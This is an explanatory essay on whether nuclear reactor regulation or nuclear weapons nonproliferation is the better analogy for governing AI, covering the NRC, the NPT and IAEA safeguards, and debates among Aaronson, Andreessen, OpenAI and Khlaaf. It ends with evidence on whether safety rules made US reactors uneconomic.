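# Nuclear Power Regulation and Nuclear Weapons Nonproliferation as Rival Comparisons for AI

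## What separates nuclear power rules from nuclear weapons controls?

Nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons both get their energy from splitting heavy atoms, but governments control them through two largely separate systems of rules. National agencies license reactors and try to prevent accidents. An international treaty, backed by inspections, limits which countries may have nuclear weapons.

People cite both systems in arguments about how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). In the *reactor comparison*, people judge proposed AI rules by what regulation did to civilian nuclear power. In the *weapons comparison*, people argue that governments should control AI as they control nuclear weapons and the materials that go into them. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because both are called "nuclear." In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that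 draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She sorted them into four groups, with lessons from reactor safety in a different group from lessons about treaties and inspectors.

### One material, two uses

About 99.3% of natural uranium is uranium-238, and 0.7% is uranium-235, a slightly lighter isotope, or version, of the same element. When a neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus readily splits in two, a process called fission, and releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. Uranium-238 mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting, so it cannot sustain a chain reaction alone.

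The operators of a power reactor keep the average number of further fissions caused by each fission at about one, so the reactor produces heat steadily. In a bomb, each round of fissions is much bigger than the last, and the reaction ends in a fraction of a second. Most power reactors use ordinary water to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more easily. This lets the reactors run on fuel with a fairly low concentration of uranium-235. A bomb works entirely with fast neutrons and needs a much higher concentration.

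Enrichment raises the concentration of uranium-235. Nearly all commercial reactor fuel contains between 3 and 5% uranium-235, according to the US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), and anything above 20% counts as highly enriched. Weapon designers prefer more than 90%. In the usual method, a plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more. The heavier uranium-238 drifts outward, leaving the gas near the middle very slightly richer in uranium-235, so operators link hundreds or thousands of centrifuges together.

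Reactor fuel sounds a long way from bomb material, at 5% against 93%. In terms of effort it is most of the way there, as the physicist John Holdren shows in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026). Start with how much natural uranium goes in. Since no uranium-235 disappears along the way, the kilograms of feed needed for each kilogram of product are

F/P = (xp − xt) / (xf − xt)

where xp, xf and xt are the uranium-235 concentrations of the product, the feed and the leftover waste. With 0.3% left in the waste, a kilogram of 5% reactor fuel takes 11.75 kilograms of natural uranium. A kilogram of 93% material takes 232.

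Engineers measure the sorting effort in separative work units. Holdren calculates that a kilogram of reactor fuel takes 7.29 units and a kilogram of weapons material takes 202. But a country that already has reactor fuel can make a kilogram of weapons material from 19.7 kilograms of it with only 58 more units. Making that fuel took 19.7 × 7.29, or about 144 units, which is 71% of the total. The share is this high because most of the effort goes into removing uranium-238, and most of the uranium-238 is gone by the time the remaining uranium reaches 5%. By then, about 212 of the original 232 kilograms have been removed as waste.

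Reactors also need far more uranium than bombs do, so an enrichment plant too small to matter for electricity can still produce enough for weapons. A large reactor uses about 20,000 kilograms of fuel a year, which takes about 2,900 modern centrifuges to enrich. On Holdren's figures, the same centrifuges could instead enrich the uranium for about 15 bombs of the simplest design each year, or nearly 30 of a more efficient one. Before the US strikes of June 2025, Iran's centrifuges could not have kept its single power reactor in fuel. Russia supplies that fuel and takes it back after use. Even at the low end of the estimates, though, Iran's centrifuges could in theory have enriched enough uranium for about six simple bombs a year.

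Another route to a bomb uses plutonium, which reactors produce. When uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 over the following hours and days. Plutonium-239 can also sustain a chain reaction. Some of the plutonium splits inside the reactor and adds to its output. The rest stays in the spent fuel until someone separates it in a reprocessing plant, either to make new fuel or to make weapons. Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding and more dangerous than enrichment, and harder to hide. Still, an ordinary power reactor produces some potential bomb material in normal operation. Specialists call enriched uranium or plutonium *fissile material* when it can sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs.

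### Accidents and diversion

Safety regulators worry that a reactor will overheat and release radiation, while officials trying to stop the spread of weapons worry about where its fuel comes from and where it goes afterwards. Either problem can occur without the other. A reactor can melt down even though its owners have accounted for every gram of uranium, and a government can run a plant safely for decades while secretly sending its plutonium to a weapons workshop.

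*Safety regulation* means rules that aim to prevent accidents in a permitted activity. A nuclear power regulator accepts making electricity from fission as a legitimate business and decides whether a particular company can run a particular plant safely enough on a particular site. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this by licensing and inspecting civilian reactors. The NRC's *Our History* describes major disputes over issues such as emergency cooling systems, the soundness of pressure vessels and the odds of a major accident. The kind of accident regulators feared nearly happened in 1979, when about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, but no major release of dangerous radiation followed. The NRC then put much more weight on operator training, emergency planning and the way small equipment faults can grow into severe accidents.

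Nonproliferation, the effort to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, depends first on which country is involved. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five governments may have nuclear weapons and the other members may not, however careful they are. Those other members may still hold uranium and plutonium for peaceful purposes, provided that inspectors can keep track of the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this through *safeguards*, the accounting and inspections it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

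The word "safeguards" causes some confusion because American regulators use it too. In the NRC's glossary, under *Safeguards*, its domestic meaning includes guards and physical security at American sites as well as accounting for nuclear material. So the NRC helps keep bomb material out of the wrong hands, mostly by protecting it from theft, though its main job has always been preventing accidents.

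### How the NRC came out of a broken agency

In 1946, Congress put all US nuclear activity, military and civilian, under one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A 1954 law made commercial nuclear power possible and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the industry and regulating its safety. The commission tried to write rules that protected the public without holding the industry back. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics charged that it was too lax on radiation limits, reactor safety and where companies could build.

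The double mandate looked to many people like a conflict of interest, according to the NRC's own account, and by 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed on splitting the agency. Wellock and Boyle (2025), the historians of the NRC and the Department of Energy, date the split to 11 October 1974, when President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act. Two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975. The NRC took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and development until it became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

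Five commissioners run the NRC. Its staff issue licences, inspect plants, enforce the rules and plan for emergencies. Companies applying for a licence normally have the burden of proof in NRC proceedings. For years the NRC described its goal as ["reasonable assurance of adequate protection"], which allows some risk. People still argue bitterly about how much American utilities paid to meet this standard and whether it was worth the cost.

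In January 2025, the NRC adopted a new mission statement, as Congress had directed in the ADVANCE Act, that commits it to "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of civilian nuclear technology (NRC 2025). That sounds a little like the old AEC. But the applicant still bears the burden of proving that a reactor design is safe, although a later NRC rule lets companies rely on earlier approvals of the design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War.

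### The IAEA and the treaty

Internationally, one organisation, the IAEA, still has both a promotional and a policing role. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations, and it was founded in 1957. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, describes the proposal as an effort to share civilian technology and stop the bomb from spreading. She also sees it as an attempt to legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks and to draw public attention away from its military side.

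The IAEA's statute requires it to seek to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. The statute lists safeguards and safety standards as separate functions. The safety standards apply to the agency's own operations and to projects it assists, and to anything else only when governments ask, so the IAEA does not license power plants. Safeguards were at first similarly limited to what the agency supplied or what governments volunteered for inspection.

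The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) changed that. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, members that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 are nuclear-weapon states, and all other members are non-nuclear-weapon states. The US Department of Energy's *The Safeguards System of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021) names the five nuclear-weapon states. The United States tested first, in 1945, followed by the Soviet Union (whose place Russia now holds) in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

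Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. The other members promise not to make or acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Exporters may not send nuclear material, or the specialised equipment for making it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those with the technology undertake to share it. All members also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

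The right to peaceful use makes it hard to separate nuclear power from weapons development. The treaty neither caps enrichment nor bans reprocessing, so a country can build centrifuges for reactor fuel, get most of the way to weapons material by Holdren's measure, and argue that it has broken no promise. Röhrlich points out that most proliferation crises have centered on disagreements over where peaceful use ends and dangerous use begins. Governments negotiated that line, which physics does not determine, and they still dispute it. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman 2026) reports that the members' latest conference deadlocked over Iran in May 2026. One failed conference does not settle how well the treaty has worked overall.

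Day to day, safeguards look more like auditing than policing. Governments declare their nuclear programmes. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*, the agency compares those declarations with everything else it knows, plans its checks, carries them out in the field and at headquarters, and draws conclusions every year. The technical goal in its standard agreement, as quoted by IALANA, an association of lawyers against nuclear arms, is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". A significant quantity is roughly what it takes to make one bomb. The inspectors themselves can do no more than detect. If they find something, the IAEA can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, where governments decide what happens next.

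### The AI vocabulary

AI proposals mostly try to control training, weights and compute. Developers *train* a modern AI model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called *weights*, until its answers improve. A finished model consists of little besides its weights. Training takes a great deal of *compute*, the processing power that specialised chips supply, and so does running a model for many users. Chips are physical and expensive, but weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

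Some companies keep a model's weights on their own machines and let customers send in requests. Others release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download. People who favour the weapons comparison often compare compute to fissile material, because a model needs chips much as a bomb needs uranium or plutonium. Enriched uranium can't be downloaded, though, and Hatz notes that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

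Anyone who wants to model AI rules on nuclear rules has to decide which ones to use. The table compares American reactor regulation with the nuclear weapons treaty system.

| | Reactor safety regulation (United States) | Nonproliferation controls |
|---|---|---|
| Object of control | The plant: its design, site, equipment and operators | Nuclear weapons, fissile material and the equipment for making it |
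| Who decides | The NRC, one licence at a time | Governments, by treaty; the IAEA inspects and reports |
| Burden of proof | The applicant must show that the plant is safe enough | For weapons, no proof is enough outside the five nuclear-weapon states. For peaceful use, governments declare their material and the IAEA checks |
| What counts as failure | An accident that exposes workers or the public to dangerous radiation | A bomb's worth of material goes missing without timely detection, or another country gets the bomb |

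## Who compares AI to reactors, who compares it to bombs, and who is accused of inconsistency?

Most of the well-known statements on both sides date from 2023, when ChatGPT was new. They come from scientists, investors and company executives, who often mean different things by "nuclear."

### Reactors as a warning

In February 2023, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, was hearing from people who thought the company was risking humanity's future. In *Should GPT exist?*, he explained why he disagreed and said he constantly thinks about the example of the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s and 80s.

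The activists were sure they were saving the world from meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons, and they didn't believe the executives who said power plants and bombs were different things. Aaronson thinks they were badly wrong and were "destroying" the human future. In his account, they tied reactors up in bureaucracy and drove up the cost, on the principle that any reactor cheap enough to compete could not yet be safe enough, and the world burned more fossil fuel as a result.

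Aaronson drew a fairly modest lesson from this. Since people can't see far ahead, he distrusts anyone's detailed scenario for AI, cheerful or grim. He even allowed that global warming might turn out to hold off an ice age, which would make the activists right after all. One reader commented that most activists at the time expected fossil fuels to run out soon, so they could hardly have foreseen the consequences. That is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't weaken Aaronson's argument much, because people who want to restrict AI can't foresee all the consequences either.

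Aaronson also considered the weapons comparison but rejected it. He wrote that governments restrict nuclear weapons heavily, and since the 1960s have given up even peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for redirecting rivers, but that "GPT is not exactly a nuclear weapon." A hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT, and he knew of no deaths it had caused. He suggested letting curiosity outweigh fear until the harm reached perhaps 0.001% of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. He also worried that if safety advocates called every rude chatbot a dangerous failure, the public would stop listening before the serious problems arrived.

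He made this judgment about the AI of early 2023, and he said people should hold their fire "until we learn more." His reasons for calm about AI depend partly on how it has developed since then, but his history of nuclear power does not.

Aaronson himself was accused of inconsistency. He had written that he might accept up to a 2% chance of catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. A reader replied that nobody could reasonably put the chance of AI dooming humanity below about 30%, which would make his position contradict his own limit. Aaronson's essay doesn't estimate the actual risk, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show whether he was inconsistent.

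Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, draws a much bigger conclusion from reactors. In June 2023, he complained in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) that people who feared extinction wanted a "precautionary stance" simply because nobody could rule out a future catastrophe. He called their position unscientific and asked what evidence could prove it false.

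Andreessen (2023) connected AI to nuclear power in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October. The precautionary principle is roughly the idea that people should hold back from an activity that might cause serious harm, even before anyone has proved the danger. Andreessen wrote that the principle's inventors meant it to prevent the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power, "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime." He considers fission a "silver bullet" for clean energy and says President Nixon was right in 1973 to want 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. He also thinks slowing AI down would cause deaths, which he calls a form of murder.

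The manifesto has a reading list instead of endnotes, and its account of where the precautionary principle came from is doubtful. Legal scholars usually trace the principle to West German environmental policy in the 1970s, where air pollution was a main concern. Andreessen's argument doesn't depend on this history, though, because excessive caution could have ruined nuclear power whoever thought of the principle first.

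Andreessen has more influence now. CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), the Washington think tank's announcement of a June 2026 conversation with him, lists him as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In his own firm's summary of that conversation, also titled *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he warns that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, and he blames regulation, policy choices and infrastructure.

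### Bombs as a model

The best-known version of the weapons comparison is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published three months after Aaronson's post. In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than even a system that matches people at every kind of task. An international authority would cover any project above some threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how widely companies deployed them. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find the projects. The three wanted companies to adopt parts of this voluntarily first, and individual countries to follow.

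Below the threshold, they wanted companies and open-source projects to be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits." They judged the risks of 2023's AI to be similar to those of other internet technologies. They also thought that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

The agency that OpenAI's founders proposed would have more power than the real IAEA, which can't stop an unsafe reactor from running. An agency that could hold back an unsafe AI system would work partly like the NRC. The founders also gave "nuclear energy," not nuclear weapons, as their example of a technology whose dangers people can't just react to afterwards.

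Altman had gone further towards the reactor model a week earlier. According to Quartz, he asked Congress for a new agency to license the development of large AI models, with safety standards and auditing requirements. This is much closer to how the United States regulates reactors than to how the world controls nuclear weapons, so it is a little misleading to associate Altman only with the weapons comparison.

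António Guterres, then UN Secretary-General, also proposed an agency like the IAEA for AI. Afina and Lewis (2023) report his proposal in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* and disagree with it. When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the work on the atomic bomb and later regretted its consequences, Hassabis did not embrace the comparison outright. But he called for an international institution to govern AI and cited the IAEA as a guide. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) describe this exchange in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They think that nuclear models distract from practical rules for particular sectors.

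Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. They want governments to stop its development by international agreement and shut down the most powerful projects, which OpenAI's founders would let continue under supervision. One commenter has summed up Yudkowsky and Soares's view as treating large numbers of GPUs, the chips that supply most AI compute, like uranium centrifuges. Anyone who owned enough of them would be subject to inspection, whatever the stated purpose.

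Andreessen finds such controls both impossible and frightening. When he wrote in June 2023 about people who would accept airstrikes on data centers, he linked to an essay by Yudkowsky. He argued that AI is not hard to come by "like plutonium," because it consists of mathematics and code, and that only an oppressive world government could control it. His own favorite Cold War precedent is Ronald Reagan's strategy towards the Soviet Union, which he sums up as "We win, they lose" and would like to apply to China.

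People can fear AI without favoring the nuclear model. Emilia Javorsky thinks AI companies are in an arms race that makes their systems more dangerous. In *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*, Javorsky still prefers the American approach to bioweapons and biotechnology as a guide.

### How many people hold both views?

People who believe that governments overregulated reactors but should regulate AI strictly are open to the charge of inconsistency. There seems to be no survey of the same people's views on both, so nobody knows what share of AI safety advocates this describes. One example is the blogger Scott Alexander, who, in a reply to Aaronson, agreed that new technology is usually an excellent bet but still argued for more caution about AI.

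Some members of effective altruism, a movement that has funded a lot of work on AI risk, also hold this position. They say the NRC focuses far too much on the deaths a reactor might cause and almost ignores the deaths from the coal plants that run in its place. They would weigh harms against benefits for both nuclear power and AI, and they want strict rules for AI because the possible harms include human extinction.

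Others in the movement dislike the slogan that regulation killed nuclear power and that AI will be next. They say people who have worked on nuclear policy also blame electricity markets, lost supply chains and wavering political support. Someone who takes this view can want looser reactor rules without believing that those rules caused everything that went wrong.

Some writers hold only part of the position. In Slow Boring's *The techno optimists fallacy*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias agrees with techno-optimists that Western societies took a bad turn in the 1970s, but one of his headings is "Nuclear fission can be pretty dangerous." He uses fentanyl to show that some technologies need limits. He argues that cheaper production of the drug over the past decade has been bad for people, and that selling it in every shop would be worse.

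Altman's investments in nuclear power are not enough to show that he is inconsistent, though they make him an obvious target for the charge. He chaired Oklo, a company that designs small fission reactors, for years, and he has invested heavily in Helion, which works on fusion. In 2023, he was also promoting an IAEA for AI. But someone can invest in a reactor company without thinking that the NRC is too strict, and some reactor investors may be happy with a demanding regulator that keeps the public confident. To show that Altman is inconsistent, a critic would need a statement from him that reactor rules are excessive, and a reason why AI above his threshold should be treated like a reactor.

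### The charge in steps

Aaronson and Andreessen, who supply most of the material for the charge, don't quite make it in these essays. Aaronson addresses people who are certain about AI, and he doesn't ask what they think of reactors. Andreessen puts "existential risk" and the precautionary principle on one list of bad ideas, as if the same people believed in both. The accused mostly agree with him about nuclear power, which is exactly what makes them vulnerable. Put together, the argument goes something like this:

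1. Governments were wrong to impose strict safety rules on reactors, because the rules pushed countries towards fossil fuels and did more harm than they prevented.
2. If strict rules were wrong for one technology, they are wrong for any other technology that resembles it in the ways that matter.
3. AI resembles nuclear power in the ways that matter: it offers large benefits, and the people who want strict rules are overconfident about a disaster that is mostly hypothetical.
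4. Therefore, nobody who accepts the first premise can fairly demand strict rules for AI.

The second premise is little more than the principle that like cases should be treated alike, and few people would reject it. The first is a claim about history, which a defender of reactor regulation can deny. Most of the accused accept it, at least in part, so they have to deny the third, and one way to do that is to compare AI to weapons. If advanced AI is more like a bomb than a power plant, then what happened to power plants is the wrong evidence, and people can criticize the NRC and still want inspectors in data centers without contradicting themselves.

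"Inconsistency" is a slightly unfair charge. A person contradicts themselves only if they accept all three premises and reject the conclusion, and hardly anyone does. The disagreement is about whether AI and reactors are alike. But people who want strict AI rules still have to explain how the two differ, and saying that AI is dangerous isn't enough, because anti-nuclear activists said the same about reactors.

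### The reverse charge

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specializes in the safety of critical systems, accuses AI companies of inconsistency. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, an October essay for TIME, Khlaaf (2023) pointed out that AI executives kept comparing their products to nuclear dangers while resisting far milder rules than any nuclear operator faces. Altman had called for licences, as nuclear regulators require, but he had also said that the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, would be "over-regulating," and that OpenAI would cease operating in Europe if it could not comply. Khlaaf saw these messages as conflicting, because the companies wanted nuclear-level rules for future AI but almost none for the AI they were already selling.

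Khlaaf bases her argument on how engineers make reactors safe. They assume that small failures can combine into large ones, so regulators examine every part of a plant separately, from the fuel and the software down to the concrete. None of those parts could cause a nuclear disaster alone. She cites the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States as an example of a tiny software bug leading to a huge failure. If present AI models are the foundations of a future superintelligence, as the companies often imply, an engineer would want to control their faults now. Khlaaf thinks developers who can't prevent discrimination or disinformation today have no reason to expect to control something much more powerful.

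The threshold OpenAI's founders proposed gave them a partial answer to the charge of inconsistency. They thought the systems of 2023 carried ordinary risks and that future powerful systems would be different in kind, so they could consistently support light rules for current systems and strict rules for later ones. Nuclear practice may not support them, even if the comparison is limited to weapons. Safeguards cover ordinary reactor fuel as well as bomb-grade uranium, because making reactor fuel already takes most of the enrichment work needed to reach bomb grade. A faithful copy of the nonproliferation system would also monitor AI models well below the dangerous level.

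Khlaaf doesn't accept the weapons comparison either. She argues that physicists understood how a nuclear bomb would work and studied its dangers carefully during the Manhattan Project, whereas in 2023 there was no scientific account of how or when human-level AI would arrive. She also opposes a general licence for AI. AI systems use the same hardware and much the same software as other computing systems, so she thinks broad licensing would hold back computing in general and reserve its building blocks for a privileged few. She would rather use the detailed methods that safety engineers already have for high-risk hardware, software and data. Andreessen, who disagrees with her on most points, also suspects that executives who ask for regulation want protection from competitors.

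Khlaaf would be hard to accuse of the original inconsistency because she rejects the first premise. She and Sofia Guerra support nuclear energy, and AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* quotes Guerra as saying "it's safe because we make it safe." *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) includes a chapter answering critics of the radiation rules. A section adapted from their work, AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*, urges the US government not to weaken reactor safety so that AI companies can power their data centers. New nuclear plants often take ten to twenty years, too long to keep up with AI, and the institute fears that officials will cut corners. The AI industry, itself compared to nuclear power, is now one of the reasons for loosening the rules on reactors.

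### What scholars take from nuclear history

Academic writers on AI use nuclear history differently from Aaronson and Andreessen. For her review of 43 works, Hatz searched two large databases of scholarly articles, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports that aimed to draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She excluded works that hardly engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendation about AI. She was not looking for blog posts and manifestos, where the warning about reactors mostly appears.

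She sorted the works by the problem they address:

| Problem area | Typical nuclear material | Typical lesson or proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | Physicists' attempts at secrecy before 1945; the failed postwar Baruch Plan for international control | Secrets leak; rivals reject plans that lock in one country's lead |
| International security and strategy | Deterrence, the arms race, limits on fissile material | Control the supply of chips; deter rivals from racing to superintelligence |
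| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA, the NPT, arms control treaties | Inspect and verify, probably through hardware |
| Domestic safety regulation | The NRC, nuclear liability law, incident reporting | Make developers show that risks are low; give an outside body power to audit |

The first three areas draw mostly on weapons, and they include several of the works that directly copy or adapt nonproliferation. Proposals for an IAEA for AI are mainly in the third, where Hatz also found a lot of criticism. This suggests that the idea is more popular with executives than with people who have studied the agency.

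The reactor comparison ought to appear in work on domestic safety regulation, which Hatz calls a relatively new category. She cites seven studies in it, some of which also cover aviation, medicines or finance. One recommends "affirmative safety," under which developers must show that certain risks stay below preset limits, much as a reactor company must prove its case to the NRC. Others call for regulators with deep technical expertise who follow a system through its whole life. Another examines nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for an accident, caps what it must pay, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. A study of incident reporting proposes that AI developers decide beforehand which events they will have to report.

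Hatz describes this group as "quite optimistic" about building on proven frameworks. Her account of the seven studies doesn't cover what reactor rules cost, whether they delayed plants, or whether people burned more coal because of them, though the studies themselves may. But an author who looks to the NRC for a model of good oversight without considering these effects has no reply to Aaronson. The omission is odder because Hatz counts cautionary tales among the main uses of nuclear history. Her examples are the Baruch Plan, the spies in the Manhattan Project and the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, none of which concerns power plants that were never built.

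## Did regulation stifle nuclear power in the United States?

Regulation made American reactors more expensive, but it probably wasn't the only cause of the industry's decline. Utilities ordered around 250 reactors and cancelled about half. They finished none of the reactors ordered after 1974, and they placed the last orders of that era in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island.

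People who use the reactor comparison blame safety rules for much of this, and for the coal and gas the country burned instead. Aaronson draws his lesson about overconfident activists from the same history. People who make this argument have to show that the rules caused much of the cost and that the missing reactors would have saved lives. The evidence about lives is much stronger than the evidence about cost.

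### A risk that never reaches zero

High doses of radiation cause cancer. Among survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, the risk rises roughly in proportion to the dose, down to about 10 rem. (A rem is the American unit of radiation dose, and a chest X-ray gives about 0.01 rem.) Below that, ordinary variation in cancer rates hides whatever effect there may be. The *linear no-threshold model* extends the straight line down to zero, so under the model half the dose carries half the risk and no dose is harmless.

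Nobody has settled whether this is true, because the predicted effect is so small. In a 2022 report on how to put a price on radiation, the NRC uses a figure of 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ cancer deaths per person-rem, where a person-rem is one rem received by one person. If 10,000 people each receive 1 rem, the model predicts about six extra deaths. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, so a group that size would already have about 2,000 such deaths, give or take 40 by chance, and six more would be undetectable. Even if researchers knew the normal cancer rate exactly, they would need nearly two million people to see the effect clearly, and small differences in smoking or diet could still hide it.

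The NRC adopted the model in 1991 as a matter of policy, acknowledging at the time that nobody had firmly established the effects of very low doses. In 2015 it received three petitions to abandon the model. The petitioners argued that low doses of radiation are good for people, and asked the NRC to double the dose limit for workers and raise the public's limit to the same level. The NRC denied the petitions in 2021.

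A more moderate objection comes from a July 2025 review by Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research center. *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits* (Nuclear News, 2025) reports the laboratory's observation that studies had consistently failed to show statistically significant harm below 10 rem when people received the dose slowly. That is a reasonable argument against confidence in the model but weak evidence for a safe threshold, because at 1 rem most studies would find no significant harm whether the model was right or wrong. The NRC also cites a 2020 analysis that concluded that a threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem, well below the 5 rem a worker may legally receive in a year.

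### When does another cut stop being reasonable?

The model affects costs because regulators built the ALARA rule on it. Under ALARA, operators must keep doses below the legal limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable." If every bit of radiation does some harm, there is always more harm to reduce, and only the word "reasonably" limits how far operators must go.

The NRC values each person-rem of radiation dose avoided at about $5,200. It gets this figure by multiplying the risk per person-rem by $9.0 million, the value it uses for preventing one death (in 2014 dollars). Suppose 100 workers each receive 0.5 rem a year, or 50 person-rem in total, and each layer of shielding costs $100,000 a year and halves the remaining dose.

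| Layer of shielding | Person-rem avoided per year | Value at $5,200 per person-rem | Cost per death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | $130,000 | $6.9 million |
| 2 | 12.5 | $65,000 | $14 million |
| 3 | 6.25 | $32,500 | $28 million |
| 10 | 0.05 | $250 | $3.5 billion |

Under the linear model, even the tenth layer saves about one life every 35,000 years. But a plant that follows the NRC's price buys only one layer. So the linear model and ALARA have a stopping point when applied with a price, and it comes quite early.

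Critics say that in practice the process didn't stop there. Jack Devanney, an engineer who helped found the reactor company ThorCon, makes the best-known version of the argument in his book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*. He thinks regulators judged what was reasonable by what the industry could afford. If a builder found a cheaper way to pour concrete, the regulator could ask for more concrete, so each saving went into more safety and nuclear power could never become much cheaper than its competitors. A fixed price per person-rem would prevent this if regulators used it, because it depends on the health benefit and not on the company's budget.

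The NRC now largely agrees with the critics. In its July 2026 proposal to drop ALARA, it says that people often applied the standards "without a reasonable stopping point" and came to expect the use of any available means of cutting doses. Companies vary widely in how much they will spend to avoid a person-rem, but their benchmarks are generally far above the official one. Companies chose some of this themselves, though the threat of enforcement encouraged it.

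This is an unusual admission for a regulator, but it is not independent evidence, because President Trump had already ordered the agency to reconsider the rule. Five years earlier, when it rejected the petitions, the NRC had explained that ALARA required reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. It still says that reading was correct.

The money at stake is also smaller than one would expect from the argument. The NRC estimates in a draft analysis that its changes would save the industry about $9.5 million a year. If all of that went to the roughly 94 operating power reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year, but hospitals and other users of radioactive material would share the savings.

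The Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group in California, expects much larger savings. Its *Estimation of Cost Reductions From Risk Informed Radiation Standards* puts the savings on new plants through 2050 at between $200 million and $40 billion, depending on how many reactors companies build and how far they redesign them. Including existing plants raises the total to between $4 billion and $70 billion. The NRC's estimate is for a rule that lets existing plants continue unchanged, which explains some of the gap. Still, $40 billion is only about twice the cost overrun on America's latest nuclear project. If safety rules did make reactors uneconomic, radiation standards can't have been the main reason. Design changes, paperwork and delay matter more.

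### What made the reactors expensive

In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, all then at the Breakthrough Institute, published *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*. It covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. It uses "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if each plant were built overnight.

Reactor construction costs in the United States fell during the early demonstration period and then rose steeply. For reactors that companies started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before Three Mile Island, the cost per kilowatt nearly tripled. Most of the plants still under construction at the time of the accident cost $3,000 to $6,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, compared with well under $1,000 for the cheapest reactors of the late 1960s. Other countries had much milder increases, and South Korea's costs fell by about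 half. Three researchers who compared these costs concluded that reactors don't inevitably get more expensive.

The American increase began before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the accident didn't start it. Regulation could still have been a cause, because rules were multiplying well before then. In 1971, for example, a federal court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to review each plant's environmental effects properly, which delayed licences for many months.

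Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied in the same journal, *Energy Policy*, in 2017. They objected that overnight costs leave out interest, which grows when a project is slow, and that the Korean figures came from the industry and lacked independent checks. Lovering and her colleagues answered that overnight costs are the fairest way to compare countries with different interest rates. Their choice seems fine for judging whether nuclear power *can* be built cheaply, but the critics have the stronger argument about why American utilities gave up, because utilities had to pay the interest.

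Interest makes construction delays expensive. Suppose a plant needs $5 billion of labor and materials, paid for evenly over the construction period with money borrowed at 10%. The total cost is about $6.5 billion if construction takes five years and about $8.6 billion if it takes ten. American interest rates briefly passed 20% around 1980, when dozens of reactors were half built. The NRC wasn't responsible for those rates, but they made any delay its rules caused far more expensive.

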